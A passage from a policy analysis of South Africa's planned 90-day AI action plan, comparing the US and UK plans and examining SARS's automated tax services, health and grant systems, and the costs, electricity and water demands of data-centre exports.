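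Trump announced the finished plan on 23 July, day 181 (Hendrix and Lennett, 2026, *Timeline of Trump White House Actions and Statements on Artificial Intelligence*). The government had asked the public for ideas earlier in the year and received more than 10,000 responses, and the plan drew on many of them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. At the launch, Trump also signed three executive orders to put some of the recommendations into effect at once.

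A database kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the plan as evaluated, with results that are not public. Outsiders therefore have to do their own counting. The most thorough attempt is the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of all 103 recommendations as they stood on 27 August 2026:

| Status after 13 months | Recommendations | Share |
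|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7% |
| Partly carried out | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

Even "complete" means only that the administration has finished a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme. The auditors found that departments did best on recommendations they could meet by issuing a document. Results were weaker where a recommendation required building something, approving funding, or reaching agreement with companies or other governments.

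The energy department chose four federal sites for a first round of data centres, and regulators told all six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres. But the auditors found no completed data centre or delivered power that they could attribute to the plan. On exports of American AI, the commerce department had received 78 applications but had not publicly named any priority packages.

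A good part of the first year's progress came from work that officials had already started. A national programme that gives researchers access to computing had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, but it was running before Trump returned to office. The energy department had started looking for sites three months before the plan came out.

### The British plan

In Britain the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, commissioned a plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor like Ngcaba, in July 2024, soon after Labour won the general election. The government published Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* in January 2025, less than six months later, and promised to carry out all 50 of its recommendations, as ITPro's *Public sector improvements, infrastructure investment, and AI pothole repairs* reported. Because the full text was public and the recommendations were numbered,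 readers could compare them with what ministers did. They cannot yet do this with Ngcaba's ten points.

A year later the government counted 38 of the 50 commitments as met. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called this "a solid C", perhaps a B minus, and pointed out that ministers had met only half of the recommendations on regulation. The industry association techUK was more welcoming in *Delivery must now be the focus* (2026), but it saw the most notable progress in groundwork such as planning for computing capacity and thought delivery was still missing.

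These are the government's assessments of its own work, and some critics thought it was measuring the wrong thing. Li, a professor at Bayes Business School in London, wrote in *The AI Action Plan and Britain’s Narrowing Path for Sustained Growth* that "if success were measured by activity, Britain would be leading the world." Li wanted evidence of economic gains. City AM reported in *‘Ambition and delivery are not aligned’* (2026) that the top British AI firms had raised more than £20 billion in private money, but it doubted that the infrastructure was keeping up.

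The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update reports that Britain's AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025, which is 5 per cent of the 420 targeted for 2030. (One exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.) The government had designated five "AI Growth Zones" for data centres and counted £68 billion of investment pledges, though these may not all be fulfilled. According to Lewis Silkin, one third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service now involve AI, which is the sort of result Ramaphosa wants from his priority on public services.

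Here too, the quickest results came from work that began before the plan. Most of the increase in computing capacity seems to come from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the previous government announced in 2023. That government also set up a fund for AI in hospital scans that year. Clifford's plan may have protected or sped up such projects, but it did not produce them in 12 months.

### A Kenyan comparison

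Kenya is closer to South Africa in income than Britain or the United States is, but its plan offers less evidence about delivery. Its ministry for the digital economy published a draft national AI strategy for comment in January 2025 and launched the final version in late March. The strategy covers infrastructure, data and research and runs until 2030, so most of the work is not yet due.

Kenya took about two months to turn a published draft into a final text, and the ministry had spent much of the previous year preparing the draft. If the South African team wants public comment on that scale within its 90 days, it should have a draft ready before Christmas.

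### Which plans governments carried out

Speed does not seem to explain which plans succeeded. The commission took the longest and achieved the least, while the American and British teams each finished in about six months, and their governments acted on part of each plan within a year. A plan written in 90 days could still work, but it would have to be narrower, since Trump gave a much larger staff twice as long.

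The plans that governments acted on had items specific enough for an outsider to check and an owner with access to money. Officials or a think tank also kept a public count of progress. These plans made the most progress where one department could act alone or where a project was already running. The commission's recommendations had none of these advantages, except for the AI institute, which one minister could launch with two willing universities.

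Because the conditions occurred together, these cases cannot show which of them matter. Operation Vulindlela, for example, combined Treasury involvement, specific reforms, quarterly reports and a national emergency. The effect of public reporting is especially hard to judge because it changes what outsiders can see as well as what officials do. Some of the commission's ideas may have influenced departments in ways that nobody recorded.

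The scores are not comparable either. British ministers scored themselves, outside auditors produced the American figures and gave no credit for what they could not verify, and the verdict on the commission rests largely on the opinions of two well-informed people. Both foreign plans were little more than a year old when reviewed, and both countries have far more money and computing power than South Africa.

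The two South African cases make the fairest comparison, because they share a president and a strained budget. But reforming a power utility that everyone agrees is broken is a different job from finding good uses for a technology that changes every few months. The record is enough to show that the AI team should get the Treasury's support and write targets that people can check, but it is too limited to estimate the plan's chance of success.

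## AI in public services

The first of Ramaphosa's four priorities, quick uses of AI in public services, is the one most South Africans would notice. Mzekandaba's report of his speech mentions no particular use, whether in schools and clinics or in "service delivery", the usual South African term for providing water, electricity, refuse collection and similar services.

The South African Revenue Service (SARS), which collects taxes and customs duties, has already offered itself as a model. Its commissioner, Johnstone Makhubu, backed the president's call nine days after the closing debrief. He said SARS had used AI for more than ten years and could offer practical lessons (SAnews, *SARS backs government drive to deploy AI for improved public services*, 2026). SARS is a good place to start because it deals with millions of people and publishes some figures, but it is also an unusually easy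 case because the law requires employers and banks to send it the data it needs.

### An assessment without a tax return

For people with simple tax affairs, SARS now drafts the return and the taxpayer checks it, reversing the traditional roles.

Auto-assessment starts in April, and by the end of May employers, banks, medical schemes and other organisations must send SARS their data for the tax year that ended in February. SARS then fills in each person's return, calculates the tax and, if satisfied with the data and the result, issues an assessment, according to SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work*. Between 1 and 12 July this year, taxpayers got a text message or email telling them whether they would receive a refund or had to pay. SARS pays refunds of R100 or more within 72 hours. Moodley (2026) explained in *Don’t let SARS auto-assessment convenience cost you refunds, deductions or penalties*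 that banking, compliance or verification problems can delay a payment.

Suppose a nurse belongs to a medical scheme. Her hospital reports her pay and the tax it withheld, and the scheme reports her contributions. If the hospital withheld too much, she gets the difference back without filling in a form. If she also rents out a room, the assessment may leave out the rental income, and she has to file a return to declare it.

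SARS does not auto-assess people whose personal details are incomplete or who it knows have other kinds of income, such as rent. This year it extended auto-assessment to about 200,000 provisional taxpayers with fairly simple affairs, according to Business Report (2026). Provisional taxpayers pay in instalments during the year, usually because they have income besides a salary.

It is hard to tell how much of this is AI. Williams (2026), in *SARS backs Ramaphosa 90-day AI plan and points to Ask Lwazi*, noted that SAnews did not specify which SARS systems learn from data and which follow fixed rules. Adding up salary certificates and applying a tax table needs only ordinary software. A learning system would be more useful for spotting data that looks wrong. SARS itself recommends "the simplest method that works", and its best-known automated service may depend more on good records than on sophisticated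 models.

### What a taxpayer can change

A taxpayer who disagrees can file a return that adds any missing income or deductions. The deadline was 23 October this year for most people and is 22 January 2027 for provisional taxpayers. If SARS rejects the changes, the taxpayer can object and appeal in the usual way.

She cannot edit figures that others supplied. If her employer reported the wrong salary, she has to ask the employer to correct it and resubmit it to SARS, wait for confirmation, and then reopen her return. The rule stops people from typing in a lower salary, but it also makes honest taxpayers depend on a payroll office that may be slow to answer. The Citizen's *Did you do a Sars auto-assessment* described a 2025 case in which one fund's mistake in its tax directives led to the wrong tax on some transfers of retirement lump sums. An assessment may also change without her asking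 if a provider updates its data after 1 July, according to Inside Politic.

SARS says that it auto-assessed more than six million people, that nearly 98 per cent accepted the result, and that many of the rest filed returns that only confirmed the original assessment. This saves a lot of paperwork, but acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy because SARS counts silence as agreement, as Daily Investor pointed out. The 98 per cent therefore includes people who never opened the message, missed a deduction and overpaid, or noticed that their refund was too large and kept quiet.

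The acceptance rate was higher a year earlier, with 99.6 per cent of 5.8 million people accepting their 2025 assessments unchanged, according to iAfrica. The difference doesn't show that the system got worse, because the 2025 figure covered only the few weeks of the auto-assessment period, whereas SARS gave the 2026 figure after the main filing deadline, by which time more people could have objected. The 2026 group also included the additional provisional taxpayers, whose affairs are more likely to need correcting.

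SARS could measure accuracy directly by checking a random sample of accepted assessments and publishing how many were wrong, by how much and in whose favour.

### Ask Lwazi and its three million interactions

Ask Lwazi is the SARS digital assistant. Tax professionals responded coolly to an early version, according to Polity's *Tax practitioners vote against SARS AI* (2024). After giving a general answer about tax residency, it advised the user to consult a professional or contact SARS. This advice was prudent but of limited use to tax professionals.

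The assistant answers general questions using guides and other information that SARS has published. Since an upgrade in October 2025, it can also give people their tax number, statement of account or notice of assessment, and tell them the status of an audit or refund (SARS, *Ask Lwazi*, 2025). The system has to identify the user to handle these personal requests. SARS's separate WhatsApp service offers many of the same documents and requires users to prove their identity before it releases anything.

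Users cannot appeal against an answer from Ask Lwazi, because it is not a tax decision, so they have to notice any errors themselves. This matters more as SARS moves the assistant towards "agentic" software, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, because a return that the assistant filled in wrongly could cost the user money.

SARS says that Ask Lwazi handles more than three million interactions a year that its officials used to handle. The figure shows that people use it, but SAnews' report doesn't define an interaction, so one person who rephrases a question three times might count once or three times. The report also gives no figures for accuracy, complaints, cost, or how many people gave up and phoned instead.

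The savings could be modest. If each interaction replaced five minutes of an official's time, three million interactions a year would save 250,000 hours, or the work of roughly 140 full-time employees. If half the users still had to speak to somebody, the saving would halve. Some of the questions would probably not have been asked otherwise, because people ask more when asking is easy.

Older digital tools may be handling more of the queries. iAfrica reported that during the 2025 auto-assessment period, Lwazi handled 290,000 queries, compared with 707,000 on WhatsApp and 1.1 million through an online query system. The assistant's share was about one in seven. It has improved since then, but a department that wants quick results from the action plan might still do better to start with a decent WhatsApp menu.

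### Choosing whom to check

SARS also uses models to decide which taxpayers its officials should check. The models sort the more than 36 million entities in its tax base, including people and companies, by how likely they are to have broken the rules. SARS's response can range from an explanatory message to enforcement.

The South African Revenue Service (SARS) uses AI to compare bank statements, VAT returns and company records and look for unusual patterns, according to Scrolla.Africa's *Sars unleashes AI on tax cheats*. The systems send warnings to a case selection division, where officials check each case against other information before anyone starts an audit. SARS says the AI does not trigger any action by itself.

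For the taxpayer, the process may begin with a letter. Williams cites a tax consultancy's warning that people whose bank deposits exceed their declared income may have to explain the difference and supply 12 months of statements. Some deposits, such as a loan from a sister, are not income. The reviewing official can spare an innocent person an audit only if the file already explains the money. Otherwise, the taxpayer has to provide proof. Williams also asks what formal right people have to human review, which data-protection law only partly settles.

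Makhubu says in *SARS uses AI to handle 3m taxpayer interactions annually* (Malinga, 2026) that higher-risk uses of AI need stronger testing, human review, records that an auditor can follow, and monitoring for fairness. These standards are sensible, but SARS would be a more convincing model if it also published how often its warnings are false.

Another set of models estimates which tax debts SARS is most likely to recover, so that collectors can pursue those first. SAnews credits this approach with enabling SARS to collect more than R110 billion a year, while Malinga says only that it contributes to that sum. SARS would collect much of the money anyway, so the models' contribution is the extra amount it collects by ranking debts this way rather than working through them in some other order. SARS could measure that amount by trying both methods on similar groups of debtors.

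### Clinics, identity checks, grants and classrooms

Some of the best South African evidence comes from tuberculosis screening. In 2021, Jana Fehr and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* on a mobile health programme in rural KwaZulu-Natal that used software to read chest X-rays. The software scored each image, and staff took a sputum sample from anyone with a high score or symptoms. Laboratory tests confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of the 9,914 people screened. Nearly four in five of those 99 had no symptoms, so screening for symptoms alone would have missed them. The software found as many cases as a radiologist but raised more false alarms, while a newer version matched the radiologist on both counts.

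This is the kind of quick use Ramaphosa has in mind, since a nurse can send the right people for a test without waiting for a specialist. But the researchers brought their own X-ray equipment and trained staff, and had a laboratory to test the samples. They also measured detection rather than recovery, which depends on a clinic being able to reach patients with their results and keep them on treatment for months.

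In July 2025 the Department of Home Affairs upgraded the service that banks and other institutions use to check a person's fingerprints or face against the national population register. The department said the old service had failed more than half the time and could take a day to respond, while the new one failed in fewer than 1 per cent of cases and answered almost at once. The department also raised the price of a live check from 15 cents to R10. TymeBank, which has many poorer customers, objected that the increase would hurt financial inclusion.

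Social grants show how automated checks can go wrong. During the pandemic, the government introduced a small monthly grant for unemployed adults and required people to apply online. Each month the social security agency checked applicants against other state databases and looked at the money entering their bank accounts. In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several rules unlawful. Online-only applications shut out people without a phone or data, and the bank check could treat a gift or loan as income. Applicants who appealed could not submit new evidence. The government sought leave to appeal the judgment.

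The technique is much the same as the one SARS uses, and it doesn't necessarily involve AI. SARS says an official looks at a suspicious deposit before the tax office acts, whereas a grant applicant could lose that month's money before any such review. Applicants were also less likely than taxpayers to have the documents, or an accountant, to correct a mistake.

The most useful trial in schools compared two ways of coaching primary school teachers, though it did not test AI. Jacobus Cilliers and colleagues reported the results in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2022. Some teachers had a coach who visited their classrooms, and others had one who supported them remotely through a tablet. After three years, pupils whose teachers had visits were better at speaking and reading English. Remote coaching improved spoken English by less, did not improve English reading, and harmed literacy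 in the pupils' home language. The technology worked well enough, and the researchers thought that visits achieved more because they gave teachers more support and made them more accountable. An AI tutoring program might do better or worse than a remote coach, but the trial is a good reason to test one against a human alternative before buying it for every school.

| Use | What it needed first | Measured result |
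|---|---|---|
| Tax auto-assessment | Yearly digital data from employers and others, correct personal and bank details | Nearly 98% accepted, accuracy unknown |
| Tuberculosis screening | Digital X-ray equipment, trained staff, a laboratory | 99 cases among 9,914 people |
| Identity checks | Fingerprints and photographs in a national register, a reliable connection | Failures down from over 50% to under 1%, by the department's count |
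| Grant checks | Current databases, applicants with phones and data | Court found several rules unlawful |
| Remote teacher coaching | Tablets, skilled coaches, time in the school day | Weaker than coaching in person |

Departments also need to be able to buy the technology they need. For years most of them had to get much of it through the State Information Technology Agency, and several blamed the agency for delays and failing systems. In May 2025 Malatsi changed the regulations so that a department can buy elsewhere if the agency is too slow or too expensive. That should help with small trials, but a department still needs someone who can write a good contract and tell whether the product works.

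### Whether to fix the basics first

In his open letter of 4 December, Oosthuizen called the president's ambition admirable but argued that, with limited resources, the order of work matters. He thought the plan should begin with clean audits, working wastewater systems and digital identity. A week earlier, a similar Mail & Guardian column, *South Africa needs an AI readiness strategy* (2026), argued that seeing Silicon Valley was no substitute for preparation at home.

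Ramaphosa sees the same failings as a reason to use AI. Asked in California about public frustration with services, he said new technologies could help solve those problems, according to SAnews' *AI can help tackle South Africa’s service delivery challenges* (2026). He thought AI could improve health and education and help the state use information better. He also warned that the country would fall further behind if it held back.

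Of Oosthuizen's three starting points, digital identity has the strongest claim to come first. If a department can't reliably tell who somebody is, it can't safely show them their records, let alone have software act on those records. ITWeb reports that SARS plans its own digital identity for taxpayers, secured by biometric checks. If every department did the same, citizens would have to prove who they are repeatedly, and the state would pay for the same thing several times. One shared system would be better, though it would need an alternative for people it fails to recognise. Tsipursky (2026), in *Digital ID and AI agents must never make South Africans invisible*, warned that connecting digital identity to AI agents could exclude vulnerable people, and the grant case makes that fear reasonable. Even so, some uses of AI don't require digital identity, such as the X-ray software, which needed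 an image and a nurse who knew whose it was.

Clean audits matter indirectly, because an AI system could repeat errors in the records of a municipality without one. A municipality gets a clean audit when its financial statements are sound and the Auditor-General finds no material problems with its performance reporting or legal compliance. Only 41 of 257 municipalities got one in the financial year that ended in June 2024, up from 34 the year before. If that number kept rising by seven a year, it would take about three decades for every municipality to get one, which is too long to delay a tool that analyses photographs of potholes. A better test than a clean audit is whether the records a tool needs are accurate, which an official can check in weeks.

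The history of SARS supports this reading. In 2018 a commission of inquiry under Robert Nugent, a retired judge, found a massive failure of governance at SARS. A new commissioner took over in May 2019, and SARS issued its first auto-assessments in 2020, while he was still rebuilding the institution. SARS had also used electronic filing for years, which most municipalities have not.

The water department's 2022 Green Drop report rated 334 of 850 municipal wastewater systems, or 39 per cent, as critical. AI in a clinic or tax office doesn't depend on those systems, so there is no technical reason to repair them first. Oosthuizen's argument here is about money and managers, and he is surely right that untreated sewage in a river is more urgent than a chatbot. But AI projects and wastewater repairs don't always compete. A small hospital trial would cost very little compared with a new treatment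 works, and cancelling the trial would not pay for repairing one.

The president's argument is weakest on water shortages, which SAnews lists among the problems he thinks AI can help with. Municipalities were earning nothing from about 47 per cent of the water they supplied because of leaks, theft and poor billing, according to the water department's 2023 No Drop report. A model could help find the leaks if a municipality had meters that recorded flow and pressure. Crews would still have to dig up the road and replace the pipe, and many municipalities already know of more leaks than their crews can repair.

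The safest uses of AI to include in the plan due in February are those where one institution already holds good records and can act on the result, such as further work at SARS or home affairs. X-ray screening could also be a safe choice in provinces that have the equipment and can treat the people it identifies. In municipalities, the same money would often do more good if spent on meters and repair crews.

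## Data centres, electricity and the export of computing

Ramaphosa's second priority is for South Africa to sell computing as well as buy it. The country already does this on a modest scale. Many African companies run their software abroad, some of it in South African data centres, because advanced chips are scarce and expensive at home, according to *The megawatt and the token* (2026), an industry review by the law firm Baker McKenzie.

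### How a country exports computing

Suppose a German company wants an AI system to translate ten million documents. It sends them through an undersea cable to a data centre near Johannesburg, whose operator has imported the chips and buys electricity to run and cool them. The data centre sends the translations back the same way, and the company pays in euros. In effect, South Africa has exported electricity to Germany, which is too far away to supply by power line.

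How much of the payment reaches South Africa depends on who owns the chips. If a South African operator owns them, the euros arrive as export revenue, though many then go abroad to pay for the hardware. If an American cloud company owns them, the customer may well pay a subsidiary in Europe. South Africa then earns wages, electricity sales, rent, and tax on what the company's South African subsidiary charges for running the site.

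South African data centres are too far from Europe for some kinds of work. Light takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through glass fibre, and the cables from the Cape to Europe are roughly 15,000 kilometres long. A user in London therefore waits at least 150 milliseconds for a signal to travel there and back.

That delay matters little for training a model, which takes weeks and needs chips close to each other rather than to the customer. It also matters little for translating archives, rendering films, running an AI agent that works for an hour before reporting back, or using a chatbot that takes two seconds to write a reply. Spoken conversation is borderline. Share trading, fast online games and remote control of machinery need computers nearby. So does a lot of ordinary business software, because a program that makes 100 database queries one after another would spend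 15 seconds waiting for data to travel through the cable.

Customers who don't need nearby machines can rent them in Texas, Norway or Abu Dhabi instead of Johannesburg, and will choose by price, reliability and the supply of chips. Customers in neighbouring countries who need quick responses have fewer alternatives, so they are probably a safer first market.

South Africa's best hope of winning distant customers is that electricity has become hard to get elsewhere. The research firm DC Byte found that access to power now matters more than fibre connections in deciding where AI data centres are built (Malinga, 2026, *Power eclipses fibre in AI data centre race*). Baker McKenzie puts the wait for a power contract in established markets at three to five years. A country that could connect a large centre in 18 months would attract interest even if its electricity cost more.

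### The 70 per cent claim

At the end of the visit, Ramaphosa told reporters that South Africa has "more than 70% of Africa's total data centers", according to SAnews' *SA eyes R100m venture capital fund to support AI start-ups* (2026). Counts of data centre sites do not support that figure, but one independent estimate of their capacity comes close to it.

The usual measure of capacity is IT load, the power in megawatts (MW) that the computers themselves can draw. The market research firm Xalam Analytics has published estimates for Africa in *The State of African Digital Infrastructure* (2025) and for South Africa in *South Africa Data Center Market Briefing* (2025). *Overview of the Global and African Data-Centre Landscape* (2026), by Wesgro, the Western Cape's investment promotion agency, counts South African sites by city. For Africa as a whole, Baker McKenzie gives 220 to 230 sites,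 while *SA's data centre boom brings fresh power demands* (Moyo, 2026) cites a report by the energy research firm Electron Intelligence that covers 177.

| Measure | South Africa | Africa | South African share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial sites, Xalam | 40–50 | about 200 | 20–25% |
| Sites, Wesgro and Baker McKenzie | 56 | 220–230 | about 25% |
| Sites, Wesgro and Electron Intelligence | 56 | 177 | 32% |
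| Commercial IT load, Xalam | about 350 MW | about 500 MW | 70% |

The gap arises because South African centres are much larger. By Xalam's figures, the average South African site has about 8 MW, compared with about 1 MW in the rest of Africa. The president seems to have cited a share of capacity as a share of buildings. Speaking in Cape Town that month, Mteto Nyati, who chairs the state electricity company Eskom, used the same 70 per cent figure for data centres.

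Even the capacity figure is uncertain. Xalam leaves out the data centres that banks and telephone companies run for their own use, and Wesgro, which has an incentive to overstate South Africa's share of Africa's capacity, puts it at only "nearly half". The safest claim is that South Africa has between half and 70 per cent of the continent's capacity in about a quarter of its data centres.

Capacity is the better measure for exporting computing, but the total is small. Africa has about 0.6 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, according to Baker McKenzie, and its projected capacity for 2030 is about that of one large American campus. *Land availability gives SA edge in data centre race* (Malinga, 2026) cites DC Byte's total of 93,000 MW for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, including early-stage projects. Xalam's figures for South Africa, counted equally broadly, come to about 670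 MW, or 0.7 per cent of that total.

### Who is investing

The largest commitments all predate the president's trip.

| Company | Sum | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | R30.4 billion | Announced 2023, to spend by 2029 | Cloud centres in Cape Town |
| Microsoft | R5.4 billion | Announced 2025, to spend by end of 2027 | AI and cloud centres in Johannesburg and Cape Town |
| Google | Over $1 billion across Africa | Target set in 2021, passed by July 2026 | Cables, cloud services and other projects |
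| Teraco | R8 billion loan | November 2024 | 30 MW extension in Johannesburg |
| Cassava | Up to $720 million in five countries | Announced 2025 | AI chips in African data centres |

The Microsoft and Teraco figures come from Wesgro's report, and the Amazon and Cassava figures come from the companies' own announcements. Google's figure, from Bizcommunity's *Google has exceeded $1bn Africa investment target*, covers the whole continent, so it is a poor measure of spending in South Africa. Google also plans a connectivity hub in the Eastern Cape.

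Teraco, the country's largest data centre operator, was founded in South Africa but has been controlled by the American company Digital Realty since 2022. Its strongest African-led competitor is Cassava, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. Open Access Data Centres, another African operator, bought seven centres from the Japanese-owned NTT Data in January 2026, according to Arizton's *South Africa Data Center Market*. The purchase increased African ownership of the industry but added no computing capacity.

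Some investors are still cautious. In August, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Equinix Scales Johannesburg Data Centre to 24MW* that the American operator Equinix was expanding its Johannesburg centre to 24 MW but had left the land for a R7.5 billion expansion undeveloped. Across Africa, only 52 per cent of announced capacity is scheduled to open by 2035, according to Moyo. In 2025 the computers in working centres drew less than half the power the sites could supply, so operators can meet much new demand by adding computers to existing halls.

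### The electricity bill for 100 megawatts

A new AI data centre often needs 100 MW or more. Teraco's Isando campus near Johannesburg, the largest in South Africa, has an IT load of 70 MW.

A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year (100 × 8,760 hours), about a third of what all of Africa's data centres used in 2025. Electron Intelligence modelled an electricity cost of $126.78 per megawatt-hour for a smaller South African centre, including on-site backup power. That is roughly R2.09 per kilowatt-hour at the mid-2026 exchange rate. At that price, the 100 MW site's yearly bill would be $111 million, or R1.8 billion.

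American industrial customers paid an average of just over 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. At that price, the same centre's electricity would cost about $71 million, $40 million less. The true gap is probably smaller, because the American figure is older and excludes backup power. Still, South African electricity is no longer cheap. Eskom's direct customers faced another price increase of nearly 9 per cent in April 2026, and Xalam lists power costs among the market's weaknesses.

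Chips cost far more than electricity, though. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in August 2025 that a 1,000 MW AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. For 100 MW, that means about $3.5 billion of Nvidia equipment, or $700 million a year if the owner replaces it after five years. If a late grid connection left that equipment idle for one month, the owner would lose about $58 million, more than the yearly difference in electricity costs. So an investor may accept Eskom's prices but will want a firm connection date.

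### A surplus by day

Ramaphosa's "excess power" is available mainly during the day. Nyati put the daytime surplus at about 6,000 MW (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Eskom courts data centre players*). But an AI data centre also runs at night, when solar panels produce nothing.

In October the electricity minister, Kgosientsho Ramokgopa, announced 4,600 MW of grid batteries and 5,000 MW of gas generation to deal with the mismatch (van Rooyen, 2026, *The giant batteries coming to South Africa's grid*). Batteries can store midday electricity for the evening, and gas plants can run when sunlight and stored power fall short. Until the batteries and gas plants are built, most of a data centre's night-time electricity will come from coal.

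Data centres would not overwhelm national electricity supply if they grew as forecast. A study for the Development Bank of Southern Africa, cited by Mzekandaba, forecasts that South African IT load will grow from 435 MW in 2024 to 829 MW in 2029. Even with cooling included, that increase would use only about a tenth of the daytime surplus.

The local grid is a harder problem. One large data centre can use up the spare capacity of a substation that also serves homes and factories. Cheap renewable power may also be hard to deliver, because most data centres are in Johannesburg while the best sun and wind are in the three Cape provinces. Eskom has warned for years that the transmission lines in those provinces have little room for new generators. Old coal stations already have heavy power lines running to them, an advantage Ramaphosa could have stressed more in San Jose.

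Operators are also arranging their own supply, mostly through "wheeling", in which a solar farm feeds electricity into the grid, a data centre elsewhere draws the same amount, and one of them pays to use the wires. Teraco, South Africa's biggest operator, is building a 120 MW solar plant in the Free State for this purpose. The company expects renewables to cover more than half of its consumption by the end of 2027, according to *Why the AI gold rush may be smaller than Eskom hopes* (McLeod, 2026).

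In Electron Intelligence's model, wheeled solar cut the cost of electricity by 11.5 per cent, to $112.19 per megawatt-hour, which would save our 100 MW centre about $13 million a year. Clean power also helps to win foreign customers, because many have carbon targets and South Africa still gets most of its electricity from coal. But wheeling depends on the cooperation of Eskom and municipalities, whose rules differ. Baker McKenzie adds that lenders worry about curtailment, when the grid operator orders a solar farm to produce less because the lines are full.

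Market reform should make this easier. A law in force since January 2025 provides for a competitive wholesale market in which private generators can sell alongside Eskom, so a data centre could buy from several suppliers instead of relying on one long contract. But Operation Vulindlela's July figures showed most electricity reforms running late, which is a reason not to promise investors a date.

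Critics fear that households will end up paying for the data centre boom. Bizcommunity's *AI data centres could make electricity more expensive* makes this argument and calls for regulation. Other customers have to cover the cost if Eskom builds lines and substations for centres that stay half empty. But if Eskom sells the centres power it would otherwise waste, they help to cover its fixed costs, and everyone else's bills could rise more slowly.

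That second outcome is quite possible. Electron Intelligence's main forecast is that African data centres will use 12.6 million megawatt-hours in 2035. Its slow-growth forecast is 49 per cent lower, and South Africa accounts for 78 per cent of the difference. David Oni, the firm's head of research, recommends contracts that oblige the first customers to pay for a minimum amount of power, and Eskom should insist on them.

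### Water for cooling, and for coal

*South Africa's data centre 'gold rush' risks resource crunch* (Reuters, 2026) reported in July that critics expected the industry to worsen electricity and water shortages that affect millions of people. Data centres with evaporative cooling use a lot of water, while those with sealed systems that release heat through fans use very little but need more electricity.

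A 100 MW site with evaporative cooling would consume more than a billion litres of water a year, roughly what 15,000 South Africans use, based on a commonly quoted industry average of 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour the computers use. That is a small share of a large city's supply, but 35 of Wesgro's 56 sites are in Johannesburg, where residents have had repeated water cuts.

Ramokgopa has said that data centres will use recycled water, according to Polity's *Eskom to facilitate construction of more data centres in South Africa* (2026). This would help where a treatment works produces clean enough water, but many municipal works do not. The promise also doesn't cover the water that power stations use. Eskom's coal stations need about 1.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, so they would use roughly another billion litres to supply a centre running entirely on coal power. Solar power would save most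 of that, so a centre's electricity contract matters as much for water use as its cooling system does.

Data centres already face opposition at the planning stage. *South Africa is data centre country, whether we like it or not* (Schutters, 2026) reports that residents objected to a data centre on golf course land in Cape Town, and that the provincial premier, Alan Winde, said their backlash came from "an uninformed position". If he is right, the remedy is to publish each project's expected water and power use before the hearing. The projects are large enough to justify this. In July a tribunal advanced a Cape Town development whose power demand approaches Teraco's entire installed capacity, according to TechCentral's *Green light for massive new Cape Town data centres* (2026).

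### What would stay in the country

Mzekandaba cites a study forecasting that investment in South African data centres will rise to R68 billion by 2029. Some of that will go to local builders and suppliers, as Ramaphosa hopes, but most of the money spent on an AI data centre goes to chips, which South Africa does not make.

If the 100 MW centre earns $1 billion a year from foreign customers, about $700 million goes abroad to replace chips and related equipment. Most of the $111 million spent on electricity stays in South Africa. The remaining $189 million or so has to cover the building, staff, repairs, interest, tax and profit, and a foreign owner can take the profit out of the country. South Africa might therefore keep between $111 million and $300 million of the $1 billion. These numbers are rough, but they show why gross export revenue would overstate the policy's benefit to the country.

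Tax receipts may come slowly as well, because a company can deduct the cost of its chips from taxable profit over their first few years. Once construction ends, a large centre typically employs between several dozen and a few hundred people, too few to noticeably reduce national unemployment.

Google is far more optimistic, forecasting that its Johannesburg cloud region will add R1.7 trillion in economic output and support almost 315,000 jobs by 2030 (Malinga, 2026, *Google Cloud Region forecasts R1.7tn boost for SA*). Nearly all of those jobs would have to be in businesses that use Google's services, since no data centre employs close to that many people. Some of those businesses would presumably have rented similar services from Microsoft or Amazon if Google had not opened the region. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to what one more centre would add, especially one built for export,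 whose users are abroad.

Dependence on American chips carries a political risk too. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries, including South Africa, could import. The Trump administration dropped the rules that May. The United States could impose new limits, and its relations with South Africa are poor.

### Whose data, and on what terms

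Ramaphosa made his fullest remarks on data sovereignty at Palo Alto Networks on 20 November. Data sovereignty is a country's power to decide where its data is held, who may use it and whose law applies to it. He wanted South Africa to keep control of its information while using foreign companies' technology, according to SAnews' *President Ramaphosa emphasises data sovereignty, cybersecurity in AI partnerships* (2026). He said the country should "absorb the capability but also be able to own it", and asked the company to share its knowledge with local researchers and young people.

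His hosts suggested open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Bruce Byrd, the company's general counsel, offered to help train models that would run within South Africa's borders. Such models would keep sensitive questions and documents on local machines. South Africans would gain the skill to train the next model only if they took part in the work, so Ramaphosa should pursue that part of the offer.

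Keeping data in the country does not by itself give the government control over it. Foreign-controlled firms run nearly three-quarters of the capacity that South African data centres rent out, according to Xalam. A 2018 American law allows US authorities with the proper legal order to make American companies hand over data they control, even if it is stored in Johannesburg. To keep control of the most sensitive records, the government would need a local operator or encryption keys that only it holds.

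South African law is fairly permissive about most other data. Companies may send personal information abroad if it remains adequately protected. The government's 2024 data and cloud policy requires local storage only for certain public data, such as information relevant to national security. It also requires services for government to be available 99.995 per cent of the time, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year.

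Tlhabi's case for protective terms is strongest before anyone signs, because an investor who has already spent billions on a site has little reason to accept new conditions. A contract could protect data by naming the law that applies and barring the operator from training its own models on customers' records. It could protect jobs by requiring a set number of technical apprenticeships and a share of maintenance work for local firms. For the public interest, the government could require companies to pay for their own grid connections, publish their water use, and perhaps reserve some computing for local start-ups.

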